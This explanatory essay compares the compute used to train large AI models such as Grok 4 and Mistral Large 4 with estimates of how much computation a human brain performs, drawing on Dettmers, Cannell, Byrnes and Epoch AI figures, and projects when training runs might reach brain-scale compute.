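In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives an unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10^28 for one of 2028. Mistral used 3,800 Blackwell GPUs to train Large 4. If they ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed, which is only a guess, training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

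| | FLOP | In 30-year lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, 30 years | 10^24 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4, on the guess above | 3 × 10^25 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Leading model of 2026, forum estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,300 |
| Leading model of 2028, forum estimate | 2 × 10^28 | 20,000 |
| Brain at 10^21 FLOP/s, 30 years | 10^30 | 1,000,000 |

The comparison leaves out the experiments that lead up to a model's final training run and the evolution that shaped a newborn's brain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* states that its figures cover only the final run.

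If Dettmers's figure for the brain is right, training Grok 4 took 1/2,000 of the operations a person's brain performs by the age of 30. Engineers would then already have a way to teach a machine many expert skills with far less computation than a brain uses, which he thought very unlikely. If the brain performs only 10^15 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took 500 times as many operations as a brain performs in those 30 years, and the model still can't do everything a 30-year-old can. In that case Dettmers was right to admire the brain's learning algorithm but wrong about how much computation the brain uses. The training runs are therefore hard to reconcile with his two claims together, that the brain performs 10^21 operations per second and that nobody can do its work with much less.

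People also learn from much less data than language models do. Cannell estimated that GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much text as a person takes in, and newer models train on far more than GPT-3. He thinks the brain and AI companies balance network size against data in opposite ways. A larger network learns more from each example but takes more computation to run. The brain needs few resources for each synapse and a lifetime is short, so it has a very large network and little data. AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so they train smaller networks for longer.

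If Cannell is right, a machine that can learn everything in advance may need much less computation than a brain, while one that must learn a new job from a few examples may need a network closer to the brain's size. Byrnes agrees that a real AGI must keep learning while it works, but he thinks the brain needs its spare capacity for less than 1% of its activity and that a compact model can handle the rest.

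Training also takes a much larger share of a model's total computation than learning does of a person's. By Byrnes's count, raising a person to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that person's work. On the same guess about its training, Mistral Large 4 took about 90,000 times as much as running one copy nonstop for a year. Companies can afford this much training because they train a model once and then run many copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

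Epoch AI finds that the computation used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^30 FLOP in about 2030, which is as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years by Dettmers's estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected communication delays between chips to start slowing training runs at about that size.
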